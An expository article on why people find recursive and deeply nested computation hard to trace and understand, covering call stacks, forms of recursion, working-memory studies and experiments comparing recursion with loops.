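# How well people understand recursive and deeply nested computation

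## Recursion, nesting and the call stack

Recursion defines or computes something by applying the same procedure to a smaller case of it. The entry *recursion* in a dictionary of algorithms from NIST, the US standards institute, describes a technique in which a function "calls itself with some part of the task" (Black and Rodgers, 2013). Mathematicians used recursive definitions in the foundations of arithmetic before computers existed. *A Survey on Teaching and Learning Recursive Programming* (Rinderknecht, 2014) reports that Edsger Dijkstra and John McCarthy argued in 1960 for including such definitions in programming languages, where they are now common. Robert Boyle used the word "recursion" as early as 1660 for the movement of a pendulum, which swings back.

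Recursion has a reputation for being hard, even though a recursive function may take up only three lines and each step in running it is simple, such as comparing two small numbers or subtracting. George (2000), in *Experiences with Novices*, calls recursion "a highly unfamiliar mental activity", and Baron and Feitelson (2024), in *Why Is Recursion Hard to Comprehend?*, found that experienced programmers have trouble with it too. Much of the trouble comes from work that a recursive process starts and leaves unfinished while it does something else.

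### Calls that wait

A function is a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result. A call is one use of the function on particular inputs, and a recursive call is one that comes from inside the function's own body. The usual example is the factorial of n, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In the programming language Python it looks like this:

```python
def factorial(n):
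    if n == 1: return 1
    return n * factorial(n - 1)
```

The second line is the base case, which the function answers without calling itself. FOLDOC's *recursion*, an entry in an online dictionary of computing, points out that without a base case the function would never terminate. The third line contains the recursive call as part of a multiplication, which needs both of its numbers. So `factorial(4)` has to wait for `factorial(3)`, which has to wait for `factorial(2)`, and nothing gets multiplied until the base case returns a value.

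| Step | What happens | Calls open afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `factorial(4)` starts | 4 |
| 2 | `factorial(3)` starts | 4, 3 |
| 3 | `factorial(2)` starts | 4, 3, 2 |
| 4 | `factorial(1)` starts | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| 5 | `factorial(1)` returns 1 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 6 | `factorial(2)` returns 2 × 1 = 2 | 4, 3 |
| 7 | `factorial(3)` returns 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |
| 8 | `factorial(4)` returns 4 × 6 = 24 | none |

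George called the descent to the base case (steps 1 to 4 in this table) the active flow and the return from it (steps 5 to 8) the passive flow. *Mental Models of Recursion* (Kiesler, 2022) quotes his definition alongside an older one by Hank Kahney, which has the same two parts. In Kahney's definition, control passes forward to new instances of a process and comes back from the finished ones. "Passive" is a slightly misleading term here, since all the multiplying in `factorial` happens during the passive flow. The function's text also doesn't mark the return as a separate stage, so a reader has to work out from the position of the multiplication sign that there is still multiplying to do after the recursive call returns.

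The last column of the table shows the call stack, which lists the calls waiting for an inner call to return, followed by the call now running. At step 4, four calls are open and three of them are waiting. They all use the name `n`, but each has its own value for it. This is the core of the copies model, the correct mental picture of recursion. The computer keeps a record for every open call. A call adds a record to the stack and a return removes it, always at the same end, so the call that started last finishes first (Riely, *Tail Recursion*, lecture slides).

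The call stack has limited space for records of waiting calls. Riely gives a small C program that counts down to zero by recursion, with one addition waiting at every level. It ran when he started it from 272,001 and crashed from 272,002, but on a later run it also crashed from 272,001. A person can hold only a handful of waiting calls in working memory.

Nesting means putting one computation inside another, so that the outer one can't finish until the inner one is done. It does not require recursion. To work out `max(3, min(7, 5))`, a reader must first find that the smaller of 7 and 5 is 5, then remember to compare it with 3. The reader can see how deeply this expression is nested, but the text of a recursive function shows only one level, and the input determines how many there will be when it runs.

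### Length, depth and number of steps

"How big is this computation?" can therefore mean three things: how long the text is, how many levels are open at once (the depth), or how many steps the computer takes in all. For `factorial` the difference between depth and steps hardly shows, because `factorial(30)` makes 30 calls and at the deepest point all 30 are open. It shows clearly in the Fibonacci function, which returns the numbers of the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each the sum of the two before it:

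```python
def fib(n):
    if n <= 1: return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

There are two base cases here, 0 and 1. Written out in the order in which they start, with each call indented under the one that made it, the calls for `fib(5)` are these:

```
fib(5)
    fib(4)
        fib(3)
            fib(2)
                fib(1)
                fib(0)
            fib(1)
        fib(2)
            fib(1)
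            fib(0)
    fib(3)
        fib(2)
            fib(1)
            fib(0)
        fib(1)
```

The listing has 15 lines, one for each call, and at most five levels of indentation. So `fib(5)` makes 15 calls but never has more than 5 open at once, because the two calls in the last line of the function run one after the other. All of `fib(4)` has to finish, and its records have to leave the stack, before the `fib(3)` beside it starts. The function then computes `fib(3)` a second time, because it kept only the first result's contribution to the sum.

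The number of calls follows a rule much like that of the sequence itself. Write C(n) for the calls that `fib(n)` makes, counting itself. Then C(0) = C(1) = 1, and for larger n

C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2),

which gives 3, 5, 9 and 15 for n from 2 to 5. In general C(n) is twice the Fibonacci number after fib(n), minus one. It grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time n goes up by one, whereas the depth goes up by one.

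| Call | Calls made in all | Most calls open at once |
|---|---|---|
| `factorial(30)` | 30 | 30 |
| `fib(5)` | 15 | 5 |
| `fib(10)` | 177 | 10 |
| `fib(20)` | 21,891 | 20 |
| `fib(30)` | 2,692,537 | 30 |

The text of `fib` is the same three lines however many calls it makes. Knuth's *Textbook Examples of Recursion* analyses a function by Ikuo Takeuchi with an even wider gap between the length of its text and the number of calls. Given three numbers x, y and z, the function returns y if x ≤ y. Otherwise it calls itself on (x − 1, y, z), (y − 1, z, x) and (z − 1, x, y), then calls itself a fourth time with the three results as inputs.

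For the inputs 9, 0 and 10, the function returns 10. By Knuth's formula, a computer has to apply the definition 663,437 times to get this result without storing earlier ones. McCarthy remarked that the function could run for a long time without producing large numbers or using much of the stack, and for that reason it became popular as a speed test.

Length and depth make different demands on a person working through a computation by hand. A long, shallow computation is tedious and offers many chances to slip, but the person can write down each result and forget how they got it. Depth is harder to manage because they have to come back to every open level. It is also hard to tell from the code, so programmers measure it. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The programmer can pause the program at each base case and look at the call stack, or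 give the function an extra input that goes up by one on every call and print it from the base cases. With `fib(5)`, the program would pause eight times, at depths between 3 and 5, so the maximum depth is 5.

### Linear, tail, tree and nested recursion

The way in which a function calls itself decides how depth and steps grow. Blasius (2024), in *Input Size*, a thesis on experiments with recursive code, distinguishes four forms. Here is a short example of each, in the same order as in the heading:

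```python
def total(n):
    return 0 if n == 0 else n + total(n - 1)

def total_tail(n, acc=0):
    return acc if n == 0 else total_tail(n - 1, acc + n)

def power(n):
    return 1 if n == 0 else power(n - 1) + power(n - 1)

def f(x):
    return x - 10 if x > 100 else f(f(x + 11))
```

In linear recursion, a call makes at most one further call to the same function. `total` adds the numbers from 1 to n this way and, like `factorial`, leaves an operation unfinished at each level. `total(3)` becomes 3 + (2 + (1 + 0)) before any adding begins.

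Tail recursion is linear recursion in which a call has nothing left to do after the inner call returns. `total_tail` computes the same sum as `total`, but keeps the running total in a second input, `acc`. Starting from 3 and 0, the pairs of inputs are (3, 0), (2, 3), (1, 5) and (0, 6). The last call returns 6, and the earlier calls return it unchanged. Someone who stops halfway through this computation needs only the current pair to resume, whereas with `total` they would need the whole list of waiting additions. Because the waiting calls have no work left, many language implementations run a tail-recursive function like a loop, reusing one record instead of adding one for each call. Python's standard implementation does not, so its stack still grows.

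In tree recursion, one call makes two or more further calls to the same function, as in `fib`. A simpler example is `power`, which returns 2 to the power of n. Evaluating `power(3)` takes 15 calls, with at most 4 open at once, and returns 8.

Nested recursion is a specific kind of nesting in which the result of one recursive call is the input of another, as in McCarthy's function, which calls `f(f(x + 11))` for small inputs. Its active flow is unusual because the inner call receives a larger number than the original input. For `f(99)`, the inner call is `f(110)`, which returns 100. The outer call is then `f(100)`, whose inner call `f(111)` returns 101, and `f(101)` returns 91. The reader cannot know the outer call's input until the inner call has returned.

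The forms overlap to some degree. `f` makes two calls to itself and so counts as tree recursion as well, and its outer call has nothing waiting behind it. Rinderknecht would object to speaking of tail-recursive functions at all, on the ground that being in tail position is a property of a particular call. He also separates recursion in the text, where a definition mentions the thing it defines, from recursion in the execution, where control comes back to a function that is already open. They usually go together, but not always:

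```python
def is_even(n): return True if n == 0 else is_odd(n - 1)
def is_odd(n): return False if n == 0 else is_even(n - 1)
```

Neither function calls itself directly, yet running `is_even(4)` leads to several calls to `is_even` being open at once. This is indirect, or mutual, recursion, and a reader who looks only for a function's name inside its own body will miss it.

### Tracing and comprehension

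Tracing means working through a program step by step on a particular input to find what it does, while comprehension means knowing what it does on any input, and why. McCarthy's function shows the difference. "What does `f(99)` return?" is a tracing question, and answering it took five calls. "What does `f` return for a whole number no greater than 101?" is a comprehension question. The answer is always 91, but someone could trace `f(99)` without a mistake and without knowing this. Tracing `f(1)` gives the same 91 after 201 calls and is no better at explaining why the result is constant. According to Knuth, McCarthy wanted a simple recursion that would resist ordinary mathematical induction, and the constant result pleasantly surprised him when he studied what he had written.

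The explanation is fairly short once found. If x is between 90 and 100, the inner call returns x + 1, so `f(x)` equals `f(x + 1)`. Repeating this step leads to `f(101)`, which is 91. If x is below 90, the inner call is `f(x + 11)`. If that call returns 91, then `f(x)` equals `f(91)`, which is also 91, so the result extends to every smaller number.

A few correct traces can also mislead. Blasius illustrates nested recursion with a function `d` that returns 1 if n is at most 1 and otherwise returns `n * d(d(n - 1))`. Tracing it for inputs 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 2 and 6, so a reader might well conclude that it computes the factorial, but `d(4)` never returns. Since `d(3)` is 6, computing `d(4)` requires `d(6)`, which requires `d(5)`, which requires `d(4)` again.

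*Mental Models of Recursion Revisited* (Sanders, Galpin and Götschi, 2006) examines how first-year students at the University of the Witwatersrand traced recursive algorithms in examinations. It reports that some students who trace effectively still cannot write a recursive solution of their own. Conversely, someone who understands `factorial` knows that `factorial(50)` is the product of the numbers from 1 to 50 without tracing any of the calls.

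This difference affects how to interpret experiments on the subject, because some test tracing and others test comprehension. Blasius adopts a definition of program comprehension as inferring the meaning of code, but she asked twelve undergraduates to calculate the output of 15 short functions, which is tracing. Baron and Feitelson wanted to prevent programmers from answering by tracing, so they asked them to describe in a few words what the code does. They also gave most of the functions uninformative names.

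## How far people can trace a computation in their heads

Someone who traces `fib(5)` without paper has to keep the records of the call stack in working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information for a few seconds. Here is what they need partway through, when the `fib(3)` inside `fib(4)` has its first result and starts its second call:

| Open call | Waiting for | Result in hand |
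|---|---|---|
| `fib(5)` | its first call, `fib(4)` | none |
| `fib(4)` | its first call, `fib(3)` | none |
| `fib(3)` | its second call, `fib(1)` | 1 |
| `fib(1)` | nothing, it is running | none |

The tracer has to remember some values, namely the `n` of each level and the 1 that `fib(3)` needs for its sum. They also have to remember the current position, which is the start of `fib(1)`, and the place to return to on each level. If they forget that `fib(5)` is still waiting for its first call to return, they may mistake the 3 returned by `fib(4)` for the final answer and stop, even though every addition up to then was right.

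People tracing ordinary code can look up some of what they forget. *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing* (Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan, 2021) describes a person who follows a call from function `x` to `u` and then to `v`. To get back, the person must remember that `v` occurs in the definition of `u` or look it up. Someone tracing the recursive function `fib` can look up its definition but not the level they are on, because every level uses the same three lines.

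### What the capacity estimates count

The best-known estimate of human memory capacity, from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), is that people can repeat about seven items, such as digits, in order straight after hearing them. They do this partly by saying the list over to themselves and partly by grouping items into what Miller called chunks. Someone who recognises 1945 as a date, for example, can hold its four digits as one chunk.

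In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan found that people remember about four chunks, give or take one, in tasks that give them little chance to rehearse or regroup the items. This is compatible with Miller's figure of seven, since seven digits may well form three or four chunks.

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, also arrived at four, but as the number of variables a person can relate to one another in a single judgement. We can infer little from it about how many variables a person can store. They asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of the others, so nobody could deal with the variables one at a time. People were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and did no better than chance on a five-way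 interaction.

How much memory a level takes up depends on how predictable it is from the level before, so none of these numbers is a maximum depth. The waiting values in `factorial(6)` are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and anyone who notices the countdown can remember them as one chunk, together with the instruction to multiply on the way back. The four open calls in the table above don't compress as well, because two levels are on their first call, one is on its second, and one has a partial result.

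### Holding variables while calculating

Crichton and colleagues used short Python programs to measure how much program state people can hold in their heads. They ran four experiments with 15 recruits each from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and admitted only people who passed a short tracing test. The researchers told participants not to use pen and paper, but had to trust them to comply because they worked remotely.

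The first experiment tested memory without any calculation. Participants saw ten pairs such as `x = 4`, each for two seconds, and then had to give the value for each name in a random order. They recalled 6.5 pairs on average when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five of the 15 participants recalled at least nine pairs in both conditions. Crichton and colleagues had expected an average of about five, as in earlier experiments with pairs of words, and they suspect that the result was higher because they put no distracting task between the learning and the test.

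The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw an 11-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. The trial ended at the first wrong answer, which came at line 7.9 on average. Someone who fails at line 8 has either forgotten at least one of the seven earlier variables or miscalculated, so Crichton and colleagues subtracted two from the average and estimated an effective capacity of 5.9 variables. That is lower than in the first experiment, but not significantly, and the two experiments also differed in other ways.

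Of the 101 errors in the experiment, 53 fitted a swap, in which someone uses one variable's value in place of another's. For example, if `a` is 2, `b` is 5 and `c` is 9, someone who enters 4 for `c - a` has probably used the value of `b` instead of `a`. The other 48 counted as calculation errors. The typical swap came at line 7 and the typical miscalculation between lines 3 and 4. Part of this gap may come from how the errors were sorted, since dozens of swaps could produce a given wrong number with seven variables in memory, but very few could with two. Even so, the swaps suggest that people often remembered the values but lost track of which name each belonged to.

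In the third experiment the participants could see the whole program, but every line stayed blurred until they moved the mouse over it. The programs had four constants and three operations, like this one:

```python
a = 4
b = 7
c = a + b
d = 9
e = 2
f = d - e
g = c - f
```

A reader can trace a program from the top down, so that every value is ready when it comes up. They can also start from the goal, `g`, see that it depends on `c`, go up to `c`, see that it depends on `a` and `b`, and then come back for `f`. Crichton and colleagues call these strategies linear and on-demand. Participants used the linear strategy in 45% of trials and the on-demand strategy in 55%, and most people mainly used one of the two. Those who used the on-demand strategy revisited each line 1.37 times more on average, and most of the extra visits were to lines with operations.

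Crichton and colleagues treat a revisit as a sign of forgetting, and conclude that keeping track of a path through the program puts more load on memory than storing values. This seems plausible, but revisits are an imperfect measure of forgetting. Someone who starts at the last line has more chances to return to it than someone who reaches it last. People may also sensibly reread a line instead of trying to remember it, since the code is only one mouse movement away.

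The fourth experiment split the operations into separate functions, which participants could open one at a time by clicking on their names. The two strategies no longer differed in revisits. Crichton and colleagues had also expected more people to start from the goal this time, because the screen did not show which function called which and a linear reader would first have to work out the order. But in 54% of trials, people started elsewhere. Many just clicked through the functions, remembered what they could and assembled an answer at the end.

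After exclusions for poor performance, each experiment had 12 to 15 people, enough to show a large effect but too few to rule out a moderate one. None of the programs was recursive. Ordinary code can still require people to keep track of more than these participants could hold in memory. Crichton and colleagues analysed every function in Python's standard library and found some with up to 18 variables in use at the same time.

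### Goals inside goals

An older study offers evidence that people lose information when they have to put one goal aside to deal with another. In *Novice LISP Errors*, Anderson and Jeffries (1985) studied students of Lisp, a language whose programs consist of expressions in nested brackets. According to Crichton and colleagues, the students made more working-memory errors when a problem used a more deeply nested expression. The study's subtitle mentions "undetected losses", which matter in practice because people can't go back and fill a gap they haven't noticed. More deeply nested expressions are usually also longer, so the finding doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

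Crichton and colleagues cite a study by Paul Ayres in which students had to multiply out two brackets in their heads. They made mistakes most often on the second. Both brackets call for the same kind of work, but students have to remember the result of the first while working on the second.

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with this structure throughout. It has three pegs, one of which holds a pile of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the pile to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a disk on a smaller one. The standard solution is recursive. To move n disks, the solver moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so four disks take 15.

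Those moves are all equally easy to make, but they require very different amounts of planning. Before the first move, a solver who follows the recursive plan has to set up four goals, one for each disk, because the largest disk can't move until the next largest is out of the way, and so on down to the smallest. The second move needs no new goal. The largest disk moves on the eighth move, and before the ninth the solver needs three new goals for the remaining disks. If goals take up working memory, people with more of it should do better at the puzzle.

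Zook, Davalos and colleagues (2004) tested 85 undergraduates in *Working memory, inhibition, and fluid intelligence as predictors of performance*. Working memory, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and the ability to suppress a tempting response each accounted for a significant part of the differences in performance.

In *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (1990), Carpenter, Just and Shell studied how college students solved Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing figure in a three-by-three grid. The harder problems combine several rules, and the solver has to remember the rules already found while looking for the next. They then wrote two programs that simulate this process, one that performs like the median student in their sample and one that performs like one of the best. The better program can manage more goals in working memory, but it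 can also find more abstract rules, so managing goals accounts for only part of the difference.

Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann (2019) connect this result with placekeeping, the ability to do a series of steps in order without skipping or repeating any. In their earlier studies, placekeeping accounted for a significant share of the differences between people in fluid intelligence. These findings help explain why some people cope with nested goals better than others, but not how quickly a given person gets worse as the nesting deepens.

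### Recursive functions at depths 3 to 6

Blasius tested this directly with twelve undergraduates, who had been programming for four years on average and had all passed a second programming course. They worked out the outputs of the 15 Java functions, which had uninformative names, without taking notes. Each function came in four versions, with inputs chosen to give depths of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each student saw one version of it. Blasius stopped at 6 to keep the task solvable without pen and paper. She dropped one function from the analysis because its versions differed by a line of code. That left 42 answers at each depth.

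| Depth | All functions | Linear, not tail | Tail | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.0%, 49 s | 80.0%, 42 s | 83.3%, 69 s | 80.0%, 41 s |
| 4 | 66.7%, 63 s | 86.7%, 50 s | 66.7%, 74 s | 46.7%, 67 s |
| 5 | 52.4%, 76 s | 66.7%, 47 s | 83.3%, 61 s | 13.3%, 117 s |
| 6 | 57.1%, 100 s | 66.7%, 88 s | 83.3%, 104 s | 26.7%, 109 s |

The percentages are the shares of correct answers, and the seconds are mean response times. Across all the functions, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points and the mean response time doubled. The standard deviation of the response times rose from 26 seconds at depth 3 to 85 seconds at depth 6.

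Accuracy was slightly higher at depth 6 than at depth 5. The difference was only two answers out of 42, so it may be due to chance. But several students told Blasius afterwards that on the largest inputs they had stopped tracing the code step by step and had tried to work out what the function did in general. Some had also recognised textbook functions and taken a shortcut. Answers reached in these ways measure comprehension more than tracing.

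This is a bachelor's thesis with twelve participants and no known published replication. Each combination of function and depth has only three answers. The overall effect of depth on accuracy is statistically significant (p = 0.034), but no two depths differ significantly from each other. For response time, only depths 3 and 6 differ significantly. The tests treat all the answers as independent, although each student gave 14 of them, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

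The difference between linear and tree recursion is much clearer. At depth 3 the students got 80% right on both. At depth 5 they got 67% right on the linear functions and 13% on the tree-recursive ones, a significant difference even in this small sample. They also did significantly worse on tree recursion at depth 5 than at depth 3.

### Depth, number of steps and similarity

Accuracy fell with depth mainly on the tree-recursive functions, which suggests that depth was not the main cause of errors. Between depth 3 and depth 6, the number of correct answers fell from 34 to 24, and eight of the ten lost answers were on tree-recursive functions. On the linear and tail-recursive functions combined, participants gave 22, 21, 20 and 20 correct answers out of 27 as the depth rose.

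The number of calls fits the results better, as this rearrangement of Blasius's figures shows:

| Functions | Depth | Calls made in all | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and tail | 3 | 3 or 4 | 22 of 27 (81%) |
| Linear and tail | 6 | 6 or 7 | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Tree | 3 | up to 7 | 12 of 15 (80%) |
| Tree | 4 | up to 15 | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Tree | 5 | up to 31 | 2 of 15 (13%) |
| Tree | 6 | up to 63 | 4 of 15 (27%) |

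The students traced six or seven calls about equally well whether the calls formed one long chain or a shallow tree, but they did badly with ten or more. Blasius warns that tree recursion differed from the other forms in the number of calls as well as in kind, so her experiment can't show whether branching itself makes tracing harder. The depths are the ones Blasius assigned, and some functions have more or fewer calls open at once than the assigned depth suggests. Her largest Fibonacci input, for instance, is 5, and `fib(5)` never has more than five calls open.

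Another complication, which she discusses only briefly, is that three of her tree-recursive functions print a sequence of numbers instead of returning a single one. One, which she modelled on the Tower of Hanoi, prints 3 numbers at depth 3 and 31 at depth 6. A student who traced it perfectly would still have had to remember or regenerate all 31 without writing anything down, and several students said that remembering the output was one of their main difficulties.

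The results for individual functions also suggest that long outputs were a large part of the problem. At depths 4 to 6, people gave 11 correct answers out of 18 on two of the five tree-recursive functions, and 2 out of 27 on the other three. We would expect such a split if long outputs caused much of the difficulty, though Blasius labels the functions by letter in these results and doesn't match the letters to the code. The collapse at depth 5 is therefore probably a poor guide to how people would do on a tree-recursive function that returns a single number.

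Depth and number of steps may also work together. Crichton and colleagues describe Graham Hitch's theory of mental arithmetic, in which the chance of forgetting an intermediate result rises exponentially with the number of calculations done since. Someone adding 138 and 326 without writing anything down starts with 8 + 6 = 14, and becomes less likely to remember the 4 with each further digit they add. Applied to recursion, this means that a person has to remember more unfinished calls as depth increases, and remember them for longer as the number of steps increases. To trace `fib(5)`, they have to work through nine calls to get the outermost call's first result, then remember that result through five more. If a function makes two calls at every level above the base case, the outermost call at depth 6 has to wait for 62 others.

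On this account, depth should hurt tracing most when the tracer has a lot of work to do between leaving a level and returning to it. It should matter little in a function like `factorial`, where the waiting values form a countdown and the tracer can reconstruct any they forget. The linear results are consistent with this, but Blasius tested only depths of 3 to 6, which may be too shallow to show people failing to trace linear recursion.

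Similarity between levels is the hardest of the possible causes to judge. There is good reason to suspect it. Over half the errors in the second experiment by Crichton and colleagues looked like swaps, and those variables at least had different names. In a recursive function each level has its own `n`, so the name no longer tells the tracer which value to retrieve. Crichton and colleagues open their paper with a short program in which one letter stands for different values in different places. Here is a simpler program with the same difficulty:

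```python
def diff(a, b):
    return a - b
b = 6
print(diff(b, diff(9, 4)))
```

The program prints 1. To work this out, a reader has to keep apart three variables named `b`, which are 6 in the main program, 4 in the inner call of `diff`, and 5 in the outer call, because the inner call returned 5. Blasius's students reported a related difficulty with tree recursion, where they had to remember two values within one call and keep the calls in the right order.

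Similarity between levels can also help. Every level of `factorial` does the same thing with its result, so the tracer doesn't have to remember what each level was going to do. In a chain of six functions with six different operations, each level would have a distinct name, but the tracer would also have to remember a different operation for each. An experiment to find out which effect is larger would have to compare a recursive function with a chain of separately named functions that do the same work at the same depth, in the same number of steps and with an equally short answer. Neither Crichton and colleagues nor Blasius made that comparison.

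## Which recursive and nested code is hardest to read

Every function in Blasius's experiment was recursive, so her results can't show whether the students would have done better with loops. A loop repeats a block of instructions without starting new calls, which programmers call iteration. Here is the factorial again, this time as a loop:

```python
def factorial_loop(n):
    result = 1
    for i in range(2, n + 1):
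        result = result * i
    return result
```

For `factorial_loop(4)`, `i` takes the values 2, 3 and 4, and `result` becomes 2, 6 and 24. As with `total_tail`, someone tracing it needs only the current pair of values. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether loops are therefore easier to read than recursion. In these experiments, some people were given a loop and others a recursive function that does the same job.

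### Recursion against loops

Several experiments have used the task of searching a linked list, a chain of records that each hold a value and a pointer to the next record. Benander et al. (1996), in *Recursion vs Iteration*, collected 275 responses from students in six data structures classes over three years. Significantly more students understood a Pascal search function when it was recursive than when it used a loop (p = 0.006). On a second task, copying a linked list, students did better with the loop, but the difference was not significant.

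Later tests did not reproduce the advantage for recursive search. McCauley and colleagues repeated the experiment in Java in 2015, and their students understood the two search functions equally well, according to Baron and Feitelson. McCauley's group suspected that the original Pascal loop was awkwardly written. In Baron and Feitelson (2023), *How A Data Structure's Linearity Affects Programming and Code Comprehension*, 101 people, most of them from industry, each read one of the two versions, and again there was no real difference in accuracy or time.

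People may still find errors more easily in recursive code. Benander, Benander and Sang, in *An empirical analysis of debugging performance* (2000), asked more than 250 people to find and fix one logical bug in short C functions that searched or copied a linked list. The bug was located by 63.2% of people in the recursive versions and 41.5% in the versions with loops. This may be partly because the recursive versions were shorter, which left less code to check.

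Two larger sets of tasks show how much depends on the particular function. Endres, Weimer and Kamil (2021), in *An Analysis of Iterative and Recursive Problem Performance*, asked 162 students to work out what short C++ functions return or print for a given input. Aqeel, Peitek and colleagues, in *Understanding Comprehension of Iterative and Recursive Programs with Remote Eye Tracking*, set 117 students a similar task with eight Java algorithms. This selection of results also includes one from Baron and Feitelson's 2023 study, whose participants described what the function does:

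| Function | Correct with a loop | Correct with recursion | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for a palindrome | 66% | 86% | Endres and colleagues |
| Bubble sort | 42% | 59% | Aqeel and colleagues |
| Factorial | 83% | 92% | Aqeel and colleagues |
| Variation on Fibonacci | 49% | 54% | Endres and colleagues |
| Reversing an array | 34% | 35% | Endres and colleagues |
| Greatest common divisor | 57% | 45% | Endres and colleagues |
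| Sum of digits | 60% | 46% | Endres and colleagues |
| Reversing a linked list | 79% | 53% | Baron and Feitelson |
| Fibonacci | 80% | 52% | Aqeel and colleagues |
| Reversing a string | 84% | 53% | Aqeel and colleagues |

The palindrome result is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). A palindrome reads the same in both directions, so its two ends match and the part between them is also a palindrome. The recursive function may have done well because it closely follows this recursive description. Loops did better on the greatest common divisor and the sum of digits, which Endres and colleagues describe as numerical calculations without branching. Both differences have p-values just under 0.03, which is weak evidence in a study with six such comparisons.

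Aqeel and colleagues tested for a difference between recursion and loops only across all eight algorithms combined. They found no significant difference, with 57% of answers right for recursion and 65% for loops. Their conclusion that students understand both equally well is too strong, because an experiment of this size could easily miss a real gap of eight percentage points. The results for single algorithms are even less certain, because each version of the four in the table got only about 50 answers.

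The wrong answers suggest one difficulty specific to recursion. The greatest common divisor function in the Endres experiment returns a single number, 10. Nearly a fifth of the students who read the recursive version gave a tuple starting with 70, while nobody who read the loop version did. These students seem to have written down the inputs of a call instead of its result. The most common wrong answer had the wrong structure in four of the nine recursive and tail-recursive versions, compared with one of the six loops. Endres and colleagues suggest that these students followed the calls correctly but had trouble combining them into one answer.

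Da Costa and da Costa (2026), in *Comprehending Python Repetition Structures*, tracked the eye movements of 32 Brazilian undergraduates for signs of extra effort as they worked out the output of short programs. Two of the tasks, adding the numbers from 1 to n and raising a number to a power, had a recursive version and a version with a `for` loop like the one above. With recursion, the students looked back at earlier code 50% more often and took 13% longer, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.31).

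Five students who read the recursive sum made about half of their backward movements to the line with the recursive call. Da Costa and da Costa take this as a sign that the students were trying to connect the call with the base case. They may also have returned to that line because it contains most of the short function's logic. The study did find significantly more backward movements when it compared `for` loops with all the alternatives together, but those included `while` loops and list comprehensions (a compact notation for building lists), so we can learn little about recursion from this result.

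### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which kind of loop is compared with recursion. In a `while` loop, the programmer has to set up a counter and update it by hand, which a `for` loop does automatically. In the eye-tracking study, the students took 60% longer with `while` than with `for`. This was a bigger increase than recursion caused, though neither increase was statistically significant. An experiment that compares recursion with a `while` loop may therefore get a different result from one that uses a `for` loop.

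Length matters too. When Baron and Feitelson's 2023 participants read a function that merges two sorted lists, they were about equally accurate on both versions but significantly faster with the recursive one, which was much shorter. Baron and Feitelson think the recursive search function of 1996 may also have owed its advantage to being shorter. Another explanation they suggest is that students in a data structures course have recursion fresh in their minds, whereas working programmers seldom use it.

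The programming language also makes a difference. Sinha and Vessey (1992), in *Cognitive fit*, tested 34 Lisp students and 48 Pascal students on recursion and iteration. According to Endres and colleagues, the Lisp students did better with recursion than with iteration, and the Pascal students did about equally well with both. Practice is a likely explanation, since Lisp programmers use recursion routinely. Sinha and Vessey concluded that researchers should study such constructs within a specific language.

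Experiments that let students choose between loops and recursion are harder to interpret. Sulov (2016), in *Iteration vs Recursion in Introduction to Programming Classes*, gave 130 students tasks that they could solve either way. According to Endres and colleagues, most of them chose loops, but on most tasks those who chose recursion succeeded more often. Esteero and colleagues found the reverse in a later experiment. In both cases, the difference may reflect which style the more able students preferred rather than how hard each style is.

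The tasks also differ. Some participants predict an output, some describe a function, and others look for a bug. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich et al., 2022) found that there is no typical experiment in the field and that researchers design their tasks largely by intuition. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) lists 39 factors that may influence the results, and warns that people sometimes find a shortcut and complete the task without understanding the code. Each experiment uses between two and eight functions, so one function that participants recognise from a textbook can change the overall result.

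I would not conclude from any of this that the choice between recursion and loops is arbitrary.

Programmers writing their own code tend to use recursion more often for trees than for linked lists. In another experiment in the 2023 study, Baron and Feitelson gave 97 people small problems to solve in any style and language. All 33 who had to count the odd elements in a binary tree, where each record can lead to two others, used recursion, compared with only 8 of the 42 who had to count the positive elements in a linked list.

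Baron and Feitelson conclude that whether recursion suits a task depends more on the path through the data than on the data's definition. Wirth and others have argued that recursion suits data with a recursive definition. A linked list has one, since it consists of a record followed by a shorter list, but it offers only one path, and most people used a loop for it. In a tree, the program has to come back for unvisited branches, and recursion does this without extra code because the call stack keeps track of them. When people had to find the largest value in a sorted tree, which means always taking the right-hand branch, 25 used a loop and 13 used recursion.

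### Work left after the recursive call

Among the functions in Baron and Feitelson's 2023 study, recursion did worst on reversing a linked list. The recursive version works like this:

```python
def reverse(node):
    if node is None or node.next is None:
        return node
    result = reverse(node.next)
    node.next.next = node
    node.next = None
    return result
```

Suppose the list has three records, A → B → C. The function calls itself until it reaches C, and the base case returns C before any pointer has changed. In the call for B, the fifth line then makes C point to B, and the sixth removes B's pointer to C. The call for A makes B point to A and removes A's pointer to B, which leaves C → B → A. Each call returns C, which is now the first record.

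Of the 38 people who read the recursive version, 18 gave a wrong description. Seven of them answered that the function returns the last element of the list, which is true but leaves out the reversal. Baron and Feitelson suspect that these people followed the returned value down to the base case and back, and skipped the two lines that change the pointers. Those lines come after the recursive call, so someone reading from the top reaches the call before they can know what it does.

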